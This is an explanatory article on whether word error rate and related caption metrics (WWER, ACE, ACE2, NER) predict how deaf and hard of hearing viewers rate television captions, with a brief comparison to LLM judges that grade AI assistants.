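# Does word error rate predict perceived quality? Caption metrics, human ratings and the automated grading of AI assistants

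## What does word error rate measure, and what is it asked to predict?

Word error rate (WER) measures how far a transcript departs from what a speaker said. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so a lower score is better. WER is the standard measure among researchers in automatic speech recognition (ASR), the software that turns speech into text. Broadcasters and regulators have also applied it to television captions, treating it as a sign of how well the captions serve viewers. That is a prediction about viewers, and counting words cannot confirm it. Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem when they use one language model to grade another's answers.

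### Captions and how people make them

Captions show a video's speech as on-screen text, often with speakers' names and notes on sounds such as laughter. Deaf and hard of hearing (DHH) people rely on them most. In *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) put the number of DHH people in the United States at over 37 million. Many hearing people read captions too. In AP-NORC's *Closed captioning on?* (2025), a poll of 1,182 American adults, a third said they always or often use subtitles for television and films. Half of those who use subtitles at all want to catch every word.

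Offline captions belong to recorded programmes. The captioner can go over the text several times, correct it and time each line to the speech. Live captions appear while the event is still going on, and the main obstacle is speed: ordinary typing is much slower than talking, as Kushalnagar, Lasecki and Bigham, in *Accessibility Evaluation of Classroom Captions*, point out. Stenographers get round this with a special keyboard on which they press several keys at once to write a syllable or a whole word, and the best-trained exceed 200 words a minute. Respeakers listen to the programme and repeat it into a recogniser set up for their own voice. Some newsrooms simply feed the newsreader's script into the captions. ASR can also work directly on the broadcast sound with nobody in between, and over the past decade it has displaced much of the human work, according to Thompson, Waller and colleagues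 (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*

Human and ASR captioning fail in different ways. Thompson and colleagues had trained evaluators review the captions on 70 American television clips. The broadcast captions probably came mostly from human captioners, and their most common faults included missing stretches of speech. The ASR captions of the same clips tended to have errors in unusual names, punctuation and speaker labels. Live captions on American television typically lag 7 to 12 seconds behind the sound, while ASR captions lag about 2 seconds.

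### Counting the errors

To compute WER, an evaluator needs a reference transcript, the human-checked text of what the speaker said. The formula is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (words nobody said) and N the number of words in the reference.

Suppose a newsreader says "the council will not close the two libraries in June", and the caption reads "the council will now close two libraries in early June". Both have ten words. Comparing them position by position gives five mismatches, because after the missing "the" every word sits one place too early until "early" fills the gap. That count is unfair to the caption, so the scoring software first lines the two texts up:

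| Reference | the | council | will | not | close | the | two | libraries | in | – | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | the | council | will | now | close | – | two | libraries | in | early | June |
| Error | | | | S | | D | | | | I | |

There is one error of each type, so WER = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

The software finds this alignment by computing the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that turns one text into the other. It fills in a grid. Let d(i, j) be the smallest number of edits between the first i words of the reference and the first j words of the caption. Then

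d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

where c is 0 if the two current words match and 1 if they do not. The first option treats the reference word as deleted, the second treats the caption word as inserted, and the third pairs the two words. Along the edges of the grid, where one text is still empty, the distance is just the length of the other. In the example d(4, 4) = 1, because "not" has become "now". The missing "the" raises the distance to 2 at d(6, 5), and the final cell, d(10, 10), holds 3. Tracing the choices back from that cell recovers the alignment.

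Von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) note in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* that different sets of edits can reach the same minimum total. If "very late" is transcribed as "late again", the software may report two substitutions, or one deletion and one insertion. The total is therefore more reliable than the counts of each error type.

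WER can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words in the reference while nothing limits the number of insertions. If a speaker says "thank you" and the recogniser writes "thank you for watching this video", both spoken words are correct, but the four inserted words give a WER of 4 / 2 = 200%. The word "rate" is therefore slightly misleading, and 100 minus WER is not the percentage of correct words.

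Before counting errors, the evaluator has to decide which differences matter. One clip in Thompson and colleagues' study mentions 30 million views on TikTok, which the ASR caption gave as "THIRTY MILLION VIEWS ON TICK TOCK". If the reference has "30" and "TikTok", a naive comparison counts one error for the number and two for the name, which has been split into two words. Normalisation removes differences like the one in the number. It typically strips punctuation and capitals, and it may also expand contractions, drop "um" and "hmm", and unify numbers and British and American spelling.

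These choices change the score. In *Beyond Levenshtein*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2024) scored the same 11,175 machine transcripts of English recordings with several tools. The average WER was 27.9% with JiWER, a common scoring library, and 26.0% after the more thorough normalisation that accompanies the recogniser Whisper. On Earnings-22, one of the eight datasets, the gap was wider, at 31.4% against 27.7%. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the difference to how the text was cleaned up, not to the alignment. A gap of two percentage points between two published scores may therefore be due to text clean-up rather than to any difference between the recognisers.

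Normalisation also removes things that readers see. Kuhn and colleagues compared two versions of Whisper and found that the multilingual one had a lower WER than the English-only one (15.9% against 19.4%) but a higher error rate for capital letters (60.6% against 32.3%). Like commas, speaker labels and descriptions of sounds are usually removed, since two captioners can describe the same music differently and both be right.

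### What "quality" can mean

WER approximates how much a typist would have to change to restore the original words. Kafle and Huenerfauth cite the argument that it best suits uses where somebody will make those corrections. A television viewer has no time to correct captions. In the library example, WER counts "now" for "not", which reverses the meaning, and the missing "the", which does no harm, as one error each. Kafle and Huenerfauth give a similar pair of captions for a 20-word sentence about recruiting, both with a WER of 25%. One omits five small words, such as "we" and "of", while the other changes "lead recruiter" to "relief worker" and "teams" to "chains". Other metrics try to weight errors by the damage they do.

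Whether WER predicts caption quality depends on what "quality" means, and studies have used the word for at least four things. Accuracy is agreement with the reference, which WER measures directly, within the limits of normalisation. Rated quality is how good viewers say the captions were. Self-reported understanding is how much of the content viewers believe they followed. Tested comprehension is how many questions about the content they answer correctly. "Perceived quality" covers only rated quality and self-reported understanding.

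Caption timing can affect perceived quality with little or no change in WER. Thompson and colleagues showed broadcast captions both in sync with the sound and with their original delay. The delay left the wording, and so the WER, essentially unchanged, but the average quality rating fell from 5.09 to 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 7. Self-reported understanding fell less, from 5.65 to 4.74. In live ASR captions, words already on the screen also change as the recogniser revises its guesses. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes these changes as distracting, but a WER computed on the finished text does not count them.

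Viewers' sense of how well they understood can also differ from their test scores. For *Correcting automatically generated closed captions for online learning materials* (2026), 144 psychology undergraduates watched recorded lectures with uncorrected captions, corrected captions or none, and took 12 quizzes. The captions made no meaningful difference to their marks, although the students preferred the corrected ones and thought that captions helped them. *The effects of using an auto-subtitle system in educational videos* likewise reports no significant difference in comprehension between automatic and edited subtitles among secondary school students. Neither result carries over easily to deaf viewers, because students who can hear the soundtrack don't have to rely on the captions. For DHH readers, quizzes can link an error to the specific information a reader misses. In an earlier study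 that Kafle and Huenerfauth drew on, 30 DHH participants read passages with ASR errors and answered questions that each depended on one sentence, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Measuring agreement between a score and people

Most caption studies collect ratings on a 7-point scale. *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) used a scale from 1 ("awful") to 7 ("excellent"). Researchers usually average the ratings, which assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Thompson and colleagues reran their main analyses without that assumption and got similar results. Viewers also disagree about the same clip, which limits how well any metric can predict their ratings.

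To compare a metric with the ratings, researchers compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the points on a graph of the two quantities follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x might be each clip's WER, y its average rating, and x̄ and ȳ the means. A useful WER should give a negative r, since errors ought to go with low ratings. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in ratings that the straight line accounts for, so r = −0.7 leaves about half of it unexplained. Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks. If four clips have WERs of 5, 10, 20 and 80% and ratings of 6, 5, 4 and 3, the order is perfect and ρ is −1, but the points do not lie on a line and r is −0.87.

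Rated quality and self-reported understanding correlate strongly. Thompson and colleagues found ρ = 0.722, and a pilot study by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues with 22 DHH viewers found r = 0.97. The pilot figure is based on averages for each clip, which smooth out differences between viewers, and this may explain part of the gap.

When people and a metric sort things into categories, such as "good" and "bad", a common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

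κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two judges each call 80 of 100 answers good, and they agree on 84 of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Their 84% agreement is therefore only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Any such figure also depends on what the researcher compares. System-level agreement means that the metric puts whole systems in the same order as people do, on average. Item-level agreement means that it matches people on single outputs. Here are invented scores for two captioning systems on three clips:

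| | System A: WER | System A: rating | System B: WER | System B: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 4% | 6 | 40% | 2 |
| Clip 2 | 12% | 6 | 10% | 5 |
| Clip 3 | 14% | 6 | 10% | 5 |
| Average | 10% | 6 | 20% | 4 |

On average, WER correctly ranks A above B. On clips 2 and 3 it ranks B higher, although viewers prefer A, so using it to choose captions clip by clip would give the wrong choice two times out of three. The overall ranking is correct because of one disastrous clip. Speech researchers mostly want to rank systems, as von Neumann and colleagues observe, and an occasional wrong call on one recording matters little to them. A regulator who wants to know whether last night's news was watchable needs a metric that agrees with viewers on individual programmes. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues concluded that WER and the three other metrics they tested could not reliably predict which of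 two captioned videos viewers would prefer.

### Automated graders

An automated grader, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. A developer gives it instructions, a question and one or two answers from AI assistants, and it returns a score or a preference. Researchers can check these verdicts against human ones with the same correlations and kappas, and a grader that ranks assistants well may likewise be unreliable on single answers. WER compares a caption with a text already known to be right, and anyone using the same reference and normalisation rules will get the same number. A grader often has no such reference, because some requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have many good answers. Its verdict is then a judgement based on the instructions and whatever standards the model learned in training, rather than a count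 of errors.

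## How do other caption metrics weigh errors?

Caption researchers have long wanted a score that reflects how much harm each error does. Four attempts recur in the literature: weighted word error rate (WWER), Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE), its successor ACE2, and NER, which stands for Number, Edition and Recognition. Like WER, all four start by comparing the captions with a reference transcript. WWER then weights errors using a survey of caption viewers, ACE and ACE2 compute the weights from language statistics, and a trained evaluator assigns them in NER.

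### Weighted word error rate

WWER came out of a project on live television news that ran from October 2008 to September 2011 on a grant from the US Department of Education. Disability organisations had complained about poor captions to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, but there was no agreed way to measure caption quality. According to the WGBH National Center for Accessible Media's *Caption Accuracy Metrics* (2026), the project aimed to build software that would automatically find and rank errors in live captions.

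In *Caption Viewer Survey*, Apone, Brooks and O'Connell (2010) surveyed people who watch the news with captions to learn which errors matter most. In spring 2010, 352 people completed the web survey. Half described themselves as deaf, 12% as late-deafened, 29% as hard of hearing and 9% as hearing. They judged 41 real captions from national newscasts, covering 17 types of error. Fifteen captions appeared as still frames, and the other 26 as plain text next to the words actually spoken. A trial version used video clips, but some testers felt it was testing their caption reading, and many replayed the clips before answering.

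For each error they noticed, respondents said whether it would leave their understanding intact, affect it somewhat, affect it greatly or destroy it. Apone and colleagues called an error severe if more than half chose one of the two worst answers, and 24 of the 41 captions met that test. The table gives the share of respondents who chose those answers for 11 of the types:

| Type of error | Example (caption / speech) | Share |
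|---|---|---|
| Transmission fault | GM sto / GM stock | 84.3% |
| Wrong word boundaries | paying backpack Stan / paying back Pakistan | 65.2% |
| Random letters | igbavboa | 65.0% |
| Significant omission, usually three or more words | – | 58.9% |
| Wrong word | blogger / hunger | 55.4% |
| Pronoun or description for a name | this man / the man's name | 53.3% |
| Homophone | sale / sail | 37.9% |
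| Repeated or small extra word | criticism criticism / criticism | 24.5% |
| Minor omission, one or two words | – / you know | 13.7% |
| Wrong tense | run / ran | 5.7% |
| Punctuation | full stop / question mark | 4.6% |

The 41 captions are spread over 17 types, so each percentage is based on only a few examples. One omission dropped the word "actually" from a remark about a smart play in a game, and hardly any viewer would notice its absence.

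The patent that followed, WGBH Educational Foundation's *Quality assessment of text derived from an audio signal* (2014), describes how the score works. The software aligns the captions with the reference, identifies the type of each error, looks up the weight for that type and combines the weighted errors into one figure. In its simplest form the formula is

WWER = Σ w(e) / N

where w(e) is the weight of each error and N the number of words in the reference. If every weight were 1, the result would be WER.

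The library caption from earlier had three errors in ten words and a WER of 30%. With the survey percentages as weights, "now" for "not" counts 0.554 as a wrong word, the missing "the" counts 0.137 and the extra "early" counts 0.245. They add up to 0.936, so WWER is 9.4%. The damaging error now accounts for more than half of the total. But the weight depends only on the type of error, so "now" for "not", which reverses the meaning of the sentence, counts the same as any other wrong word. Raters also have to judge whether an omission is minor or significant. A missing "not" counts 0.137 if the rater considers it minor and 0.589 if the rater considers it significant.

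The project's team applied WWER to 20 news programmes. Romero-Fresco and Fresno report in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* that only 55% of the programmes had captions of good accuracy, and 10% had captions too poor to serve their audience. The developers also hoped to estimate the score with speech recognition alone, without a clean transcript. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues report that a patent dispute took the recognition method out of use, and the exact weights were lost with it. On advice from the centre in Boston, these researchers used the survey percentages in place of the lost weights and had teams of three or four raters classify every error by hand.

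In their pilot study, the median WER was 24.6% and the median WWER was 10.6%, yet the two scores correlated at r = 0.96. The weights lowered the scores but left the clips in almost the same order. One likely reason is that clips with many errors contain more of every type. The original weights might have separated the clips better, although nobody can check this now.

### Automated-Caption Evaluation

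Kafle and Huenerfauth designed ACE in 2017 for a different setting, an impromptu meeting between a deaf and a hearing colleague with no captioner available. They wanted to know which speech recogniser would serve the deaf person best. They started from reading research, which suggests that some deaf adults pick out the main content words of a sentence and build its meaning from those. In eye-tracking studies, deaf readers looked directly at only about 30% of the words and tended to skip the predictable ones. An error in a word the reader could have guessed should therefore harm comprehension less.

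ACE gives each error an impact score between 0 and 1:

I(e) = αE(w) + (1 − α)D(w, e)

Here w is the word the speaker said and e is the error that replaced it. E measures how hard w is to predict from its context, D measures how much e differs from w in meaning, and α sets the relative weight of E and D.

To estimate E, Kafle and Huenerfauth used n-gram models, which record how often sequences of up to five words occur in a body of text. They trained the models on telephone conversations and TED talks. The models propose words for a given position, working separately from the words before it and the words after it. If a long sequence never occurs in the training text, the model drops a word of context and multiplies the score by 0.4. The 20 best candidates then receive probabilities that add up to 1, and E is the entropy of those probabilities,

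E(w) = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

summed over the candidates c and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

In the sentence "The ___ was barking at the mailman", a model might give "dog" a probability of 90% and divide the rest equally among 19 other words. The entropy, E, is then 0.62 using natural logarithms, about a fifth of the maximum of 3.00 for 20 candidates. Entropy is much closer to the maximum after "The meeting is scheduled on", where many days and dates are plausible. E depends only on the model's predictions for the position, so it would still be low if the speaker had said "seal" instead of "dog", even though no reader could guess that word.

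ACE calculates D with word2vec, a Google tool that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the distance between two lists roughly measures the difference in meaning. "Request" for "requested" gets a small distance, and "launch" for "college" a large one. Missing and extra words have no counterpart to compare, so ACE sets D to 0.05 times the number of letters in the word. This is crude because a missing "not" and a missing "the" both get a D of 0.15, so their scores can differ only through E.

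Kafle and Huenerfauth tried a range of values for α and chose 0.65, which best predicted the answers in the earlier quiz on passages with ASR errors. Unpredictability (E) therefore counts almost twice as much as distance in meaning (D). Suppose a caption has "request" for "requested" in a position that is hard to predict, with E = 0.9 and D = 0.1. The impact is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.62. A badly wrong word in an easily predicted position, with E = 0.1 and D = 0.8, has an impact of only 0.35. That makes sense if readers can correct the second error from context, but it also means that ACE can give a high impact score to a harmless change of ending.

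The last step turns the impacts into a score for the whole sentence. Kafle and Huenerfauth first considered adding them up and dividing by N, as WER does with its errors. They rejected this because one error can make another worse, and because the result could never exceed WER. The final formula uses only the worst error:

ACE = max I(e) / (log N − log n)

where N is the number of words in the reference and n the number of errors. Their reasoning was that one major error can ruin a sentence however good the rest of it is. Extra correct words help the reader a little, which is why N appears as a logarithm. Suppose the worst error in a 20-word sentence has an impact of 0.6. With natural logarithms, ACE is 0.20 if it is the only error, 0.43 if there are five errors and 0.87 if there are ten. WER rises tenfold over the same range.

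The denominator is also the logarithm of N/n, which is 1 divided by WER when both metrics count the same errors. ACE therefore still depends on WER, and two texts with equal WER can differ in ACE only because of their worst errors. The formula fails for very bad captions, because the denominator is zero when there are as many errors as words.

### One sentence, two transcripts

Kafle and Huenerfauth illustrate ACE with the recruiting sentence mentioned earlier, whose two transcripts each have five errors in 20 words. The "relief worker" transcript has three wrong words and lacks "based" and "the". The other transcript lacks five small words, but a reader can still follow it. WER is 0.25 for both, while ACE is 0.65 for the "relief worker" transcript and 0.28 for the other.

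Both have the same denominator, log 20 − log 5 = log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. Multiplying each by 1.39 gives the impact of the worst error, about 0.90 in the "relief worker" transcript and 0.39 in the clipped one. All five words missing from the clipped transcript have two letters, so D is 0.10 for each and contributes 0.035 of the 0.39, while E contributes the rest.

WWER separates the two transcripts as well. If a rater files the missing words under minor omissions and the three replacements under wrong words, the survey percentages give these results:

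| | "Relief worker" transcript | Clipped transcript | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| WWER | 9.7% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| ACE | 0.65 | 0.28 | 2.3 |

This example shows that WER misses something, but a metric wouldn't need a language model to detect it. A rule that penalizes wrong words more than missing small words would be enough.

### The 2017 test with deaf and hard of hearing readers

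Kafle and Huenerfauth then tested whether DHH readers agree with ACE when two texts have the same WER. To collect real recognition errors, they used staged videos in which an actor speaks to the camera as if in a business meeting, and ran the audio through CMU Sphinx, a recogniser they expected to make many mistakes. For each of 45 sentences from the script, a program searched combinations of those errors for two texts with identical WER, one with a high ACE score and one with a low one. WER stayed between about 0.25 and 0.30, which they considered realistic for a commercial recogniser in a noisy office.

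Thirty DHH people from the Rochester Institute of Technology and the surrounding area took part. Their average age was 23.5, and all regularly used captions on television. Each saw the 45 pairs side by side and rated both texts on a ten-step scale from "Useless" to "Useful", giving 2,700 ratings. The median difference within a pair was 2.5 steps in favour of the text with the better ACE score. Spearman's correlation with the ratings was 0.74 for ACE and 0.11 for WER. Kafle and Huenerfauth report both correlations as positive even though lower scores are better on both metrics, so the figures presumably show only the strength of the relationship.

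The preference within pairs is the more reliable result. The two texts in a pair had the same WER, so WER could not have predicted which one people would rate higher, and ACE usually could. The gap between the correlations of 0.74 and 0.11 is harder to interpret because the choice of texts favored ACE. The program had picked texts with contrasting ACE scores, but their WER hardly varied, which made a strong correlation with ratings unlikely.

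The reference text was also on screen above each pair, so participants could compare every caption with what the speaker had really said, which no television viewer can do. "Relief worker" is an obvious mistake when the right words are in view, though without them it might pass as an odd but believable detail. The 
captions were also single sentences from an imaginary meeting, whereas television programmes have several speakers, moving pictures and captions that run late.

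### What ACE2 changed

In *Predicting the Understandability of Imperfect English Captions for People Who Are Deaf* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2019), the same researchers compared several ways of estimating a word's importance and chose a neural language model, which can use more of the surrounding text than a five-word sequence. Their revised metric, ACE2, also no longer relies on the worst error alone and spreads the effect of each error to the words around it. If a caption has "kitten" for "kitchen", the next word, "area", is correct but harder to understand because the reader has lost the clue that explains it.

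ACE2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the 2017 ratings. Kafle and Huenerfauth then ran a new study in which 12 DHH participants judged 60 texts from three recognisers. ACE2 correlated better with these judgements than the original ACE did (0.55 against 0.39), but both figures are well below those from the 2017 texts, where a program had chosen the contrasts.

They also compared ACE2 with six other metrics, and the results suggest that simpler scores can come close. WWER reached 0.74. Word Information Lost, which counts matching words and has no information about meaning, reached 0.79. Its formula is

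WIL = 1 − H² / (N × P)

where H is the number of correct words, N the number of words in the reference and P the number in the caption. Both recruiting transcripts have 15 correct words. The clipped one contains nothing else, so its score is 1 − 15²/(20 × 15) = 25%. The "relief worker" transcript has 18 words, three of them false, and scores 37.5%. A wrong word costs more than a missing one because it both loses a spoken word and puts a false one on screen. Some of ACE's advantage over WER may therefore come from this distinction and not from its estimates of meaning.

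Neither version of ACE is fully automatic in practice, because both score one sentence at a time and somebody must first match the caption sentences to those in the reference. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues found this difficult where a captioner had paraphrased or skipped whole sentences. For clips with several sentences, they averaged the scores, as the metric's developers recommended. Averaging weakens the idea that one terrible error can spoil everything. If nine sentences score a perfect 0 and the tenth scores 0.65, the clip scores 0.065.

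ACE and ACE2 also came from work on meetings and classrooms, where the language may be very different from that of television sport or a talk show. Kuhn and Zimmermann (2026) note in *OpenWER* that metrics with machine-learned components perform poorly on material unlike their training data and do not necessarily beat WER. They add that no alternative to WER has yet been widely adopted.

### NER

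NER began with respeakers, who often shorten what they hear so that they can keep up. WER counts every omitted word as an error. In *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, Romero-Fresco and Martinez give the example of a speaker who pads a remark about a good performance with "well, you know", "I mean, yeah" and "isn't it, really?". The caption keeps everything of substance in two short sentences, but it omits 11 of the 25 spoken words and changes one, so its WER is 48%.

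The formula for NER is

NER = (N − E − R) / N × 100

where N is the number of words, E the total deduction for edition errors and R the total deduction for recognition errors. An edition error is a harmful omission or change by the captioner. A recognition error is a wrong word that comes from the software or from a slip in speaking or typing. If a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the evaluator records it as a correct edition and deducts nothing.

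The deduction depends on what the error does to the viewer:

| Severity | Deduction | Recognition error (caption / speech) | Edition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | For people are missing / Four people are missing | A detail is missing |
| Standard | 0.5 | a buy you a bull asset / a valuable asset | A whole statement is missing, or the rest makes no sense |
| Serious | 1 | He never talks dirty / He never talks to Rudy | The caption gives a false meaning |

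These levels grew out of comments from deaf viewers in a European research project. One viewer, who could easily work out the correct word from some errors, said "I'm deaf, not stupid". Another said that some errors were really lies.

The evaluator judges omissions by dividing speech into idea units. An independent unit makes sense as a full message, and a dependent unit adds a detail such as when or where. Romero-Fresco and Martinez give the example of a news item about a house fire. Its second sentence reports that the blaze started "this morning" and "at the front of the house". The deduction is 0.25 if the captioner leaves out "this morning" and 0.5 if the whole sentence is missing. WER would count 11 errors for the missing sentence, one for each word.

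Respondents to the 2010 survey rated random letters as severe more often than wrong words (65% against 55%), whereas NER deducts 0.5 for nonsense and 1 for a believable falsehood. NER penalises the falsehood more because viewers can see that "a buy you a bull asset" is a mistake but have no sign that "He never talks dirty" is wrong. A survey can easily understate that danger. When respondents saw only a still frame, they could not object to a false word they took to be right, and when they saw the correct text beside the caption, it could no longer mislead them. They were also asked about understanding, which is not quite the same as whether they were misinformed.

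Captions need a score of at least 98 to be acceptable, which allows two points of deductions per 100 words, or eight minor errors, four standard errors or two serious ones. For example, Romero-Fresco and Fresno report 307 errors in an hour of stenographers' captions, of which 78% were minor, 18% standard and 4% serious. The average deduction per error was therefore 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.325, and the total was about 100 points. At roughly 180 words a minute, an hour of speech has 10,800 words, so the score is 99.1, matching the average they report.

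Most of the NER scale is never used. Romero-Fresco and Fresno also convert NER scores to marks out of ten, in which 95.7 becomes 0, 98.4 becomes 6 and 99.1 becomes 7.5. A score of 96 is therefore close to the bottom mark, even though it looks high.

NER also counts errors in punctuation and speaker labels, which WER and ACE2 leave out. This can change a score considerably. When Romero-Fresco and Fresno assessed automatic captions from Microsoft and Google in 2018, punctuation made up 44% of the errors. Excluding these errors raised the average score from 95.7 to 97.3. Most were minor, but several in a row made the text hard to follow, so a viewer might not see them as separate minor errors.

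Scoring captions this way is laborious. The evaluator needs a verbatim transcript, captions aligned with it, and the video to check who is speaking and what is on screen. The University of Melbourne notes that scoring a programme can take 10 to 15 times its running time. At that rate, scoring the 798 minutes of captions in Romero-Fresco and Fresno's study would take between 133 and 200 hours. Researchers have begun to try using language models to do the scoring.

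Regulators in several countries use NER, and an executive at the captioning company Ai-Media has praised its scores as consistent with viewers' perceptions of quality. Its severity levels draw on what deaf viewers said about errors, but that doesn't show that the final scores match deaf viewers' ratings of actual programmes. Thompson and colleagues found that nobody had explicitly compared the two before their own study in 2026.

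## Do viewers' ratings of television captions follow the scores?

In the first studies of live American television, viewers' ratings of live captions had only a weak to moderate correlation with WER, WWER, ACE and ACE2. Viewers clearly preferred captions that professionals had prepared offline to live ones. Many of their comments concerned things these four metrics leave out, such as who is speaking and whether the captions cover the picture, which helps to explain why the correlation wasn't stronger.

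### The first small tests

A 2022 study compared WER and ACE using 15 participants' ratings of live television captions. WER correlated slightly better with the ratings, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. ACE had done far better than WER in 2017, but on texts that a program had picked for their contrasting ACE scores.

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues repeated the method in their pilot study, with WWER instead of ACE. The 22 DHH viewers watched 20 silent clips from a documentary about Kurt Cobain, a football highlights reel, ABC News and a CNN town hall. Sixteen clips had the broadcast captions, including their original delay. The other four had captions from Rev.com, a company that prepares captions offline and claims 99% accuracy. The researchers did not tell the viewers that the captions came from two sources. For the scores, they used Rev's text as the reference transcript.

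For the broadcast captions, rated quality correlated with WER at r = −0.26 and with WWER at −0.15. The correlations with self-reported understanding were weaker, at −0.16 and −0.06. WER therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in quality ratings, and sixteen clips are too few to distinguish that from no relationship.

The ratings of the Rev captions surprised the researchers more. They had expected "very good" or "excellent", but the average was 5.28 out of 7, or "good". The broadcast captions averaged 3.09. The worst-rated Rev clip scored no higher than the best-rated broadcast clip. For two of the four Rev clips, half the viewers said they had noticed errors. If viewers could not tell live captions from careful offline ones, we could hardly expect any accuracy metric to predict their ratings.

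### The main study

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues considered four explanations for these lukewarm ratings. Viewers might associate the captions' scrolling style with poor live captioning. Some might have had trouble reading English. The missing soundtrack might have affected their judgement, or Rev's captions might have been worse than its competitors'.

The main study tested these possibilities with 54 DHH and 17 hearing viewers. It used 36 clips of about 20 to 40 seconds, nine each from *The Amazing Race* (a competition show), CBS News, the local news and sport on Fox 5 DC, and the talk show *The Real*. Each clip had captions from three sources, each shown in two styles. The sources were the original broadcast, Rev and its competitor 3PlayMedia. The styles were roll-up captions, which scroll upwards as new words arrive, as on live television, and pop-on captions, which appear and disappear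 a few lines at a time, as on streaming services. This made 216 versions, and each viewer saw 24.

This time the sound was on, and the researchers retimed the broadcast captions to match it, because delay would also have affected the ratings. Viewers rated each clip's captions from 1 to 7. Most also took a short English test at the end.

Both DHH and hearing viewers rated the broadcast captions significantly lower than either set of offline captions. Neither group's ratings differed significantly between Rev and 3PlayMedia or between the two styles. English test scores correlated only weakly with DHH viewers' ratings (between 0.15 and 0.23), but nearly all participants described their English as good, so the study provides little evidence about weaker readers.

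The researchers then compared each broadcast clip's average rating with its score on the four metrics. A useful metric should have a correlation close to −1:

| Metric | Pop-on | Roll-up |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| WWER | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| ACE | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.53 |

The conclusion's description of these correlations as "weak to moderate" fits better than the abstract's "weak". WER accounts for 13% of the variation in pop-on ratings and 19% in roll-up ratings, while ACE2 accounts for 40% and 28%.

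A rough calculation shows how useful correlations of this size are for choosing between two clips. If scores and ratings both follow a normal distribution, the chance that a metric favours the better-rated of two randomly chosen clips is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(|r|) / π

WER in pop-on style (r = −0.36) would rank two programmes in the same order as viewers 62% of the time. For ACE2 (r = −0.63) the figure is 72%, and for a coin toss it is 50%. These metrics therefore contain some information about what viewers like, but a regulator who used WER to compare two programmes would often get the order wrong. A larger study in 2026 found stronger correlations for broadcast captions.

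### The same scores, programme by programme

The published appendix lists the scores and average ratings of all 36 clips, which makes it possible to see where WER and viewers disagree. The following averages are a calculation from Arroyo Chavez and colleagues' table, with nine clips per programme:

| Programme | WER | ACE2 | Pop-on rating | Roll-up rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 11.9% | 0.31 | 4.25 | 4.60 |
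| *The Amazing Race* | 19.5% | 0.34 | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| *The Real* | 31.1% | 0.50 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Fox 5 DC | 37.1% | 0.72 | 2.97 | 3.33 |

All four metrics rank the programmes in this order. Viewers also rated Fox 5's captions worst, but their ratings of the other programmes did not follow the metrics. *The Real* had more than two and a half times as many errors per word as CBS News, yet viewers rated it slightly higher in pop-on style and slightly lower in roll-up. A straight line fitted to all 36 clips predicts that its ratings would be about 0.6 points lower than those of CBS News in pop-on style and 0.7 lower in roll-up.

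Only about eight viewers rated each clip, too few to conclude that people preferred the talk show's captions, but the result does show that a large gap in WER can go with almost no gap in ratings. One possible reason is that viewers demand more accuracy from some programmes than from others. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues cite earlier research in which DHH people prioritised accurate captions for news and politics. A garbled joke on a talk show may bother them less than a garbled news report, but the study did not test this.

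Single clips can differ even more. Two of the Fox 5 clips had almost the same WER, 51.9% and 52.6%, but in pop-on style, viewers rated the first 5.38 on average and the second 1.17. ACE2 at least put them in the right order, with scores of 0.76 and 0.97.

ACE2's lead over the other metrics also depends heavily on Fox 5. Without Fox 5's nine clips, ACE2's correlation with ratings weakens from −0.63 to −0.33 for pop-on captions and from −0.53 to −0.38 for roll-up captions. WER's correlation weakens to −0.12 for pop-on but is −0.47 for roll-up, stronger than ACE2's. The evidence that ACE2 predicts television ratings better than WER is therefore weaker than it appears in the table of correlations.

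### What the viewers said

During the sessions, viewers also answered open questions in sign language, speech or text. The researchers sorted the answers into complaints about errors, captions that were hard to follow, and the captions' appearance. Some questions were leading, such as whether the captions had blocked anything important or contained too much text. So the answers show that these problems exist, but not how often viewers would have raised them unprompted.

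Many viewers mentioned misspellings, bad punctuation and missing words, but not everyone marked the captions down for them. One deaf participant noticed mistakes and still thought the captions were fine, because "with live TV, you can't have awesome captions". Two people can therefore see the same error and rate the captions differently because they expected different things.

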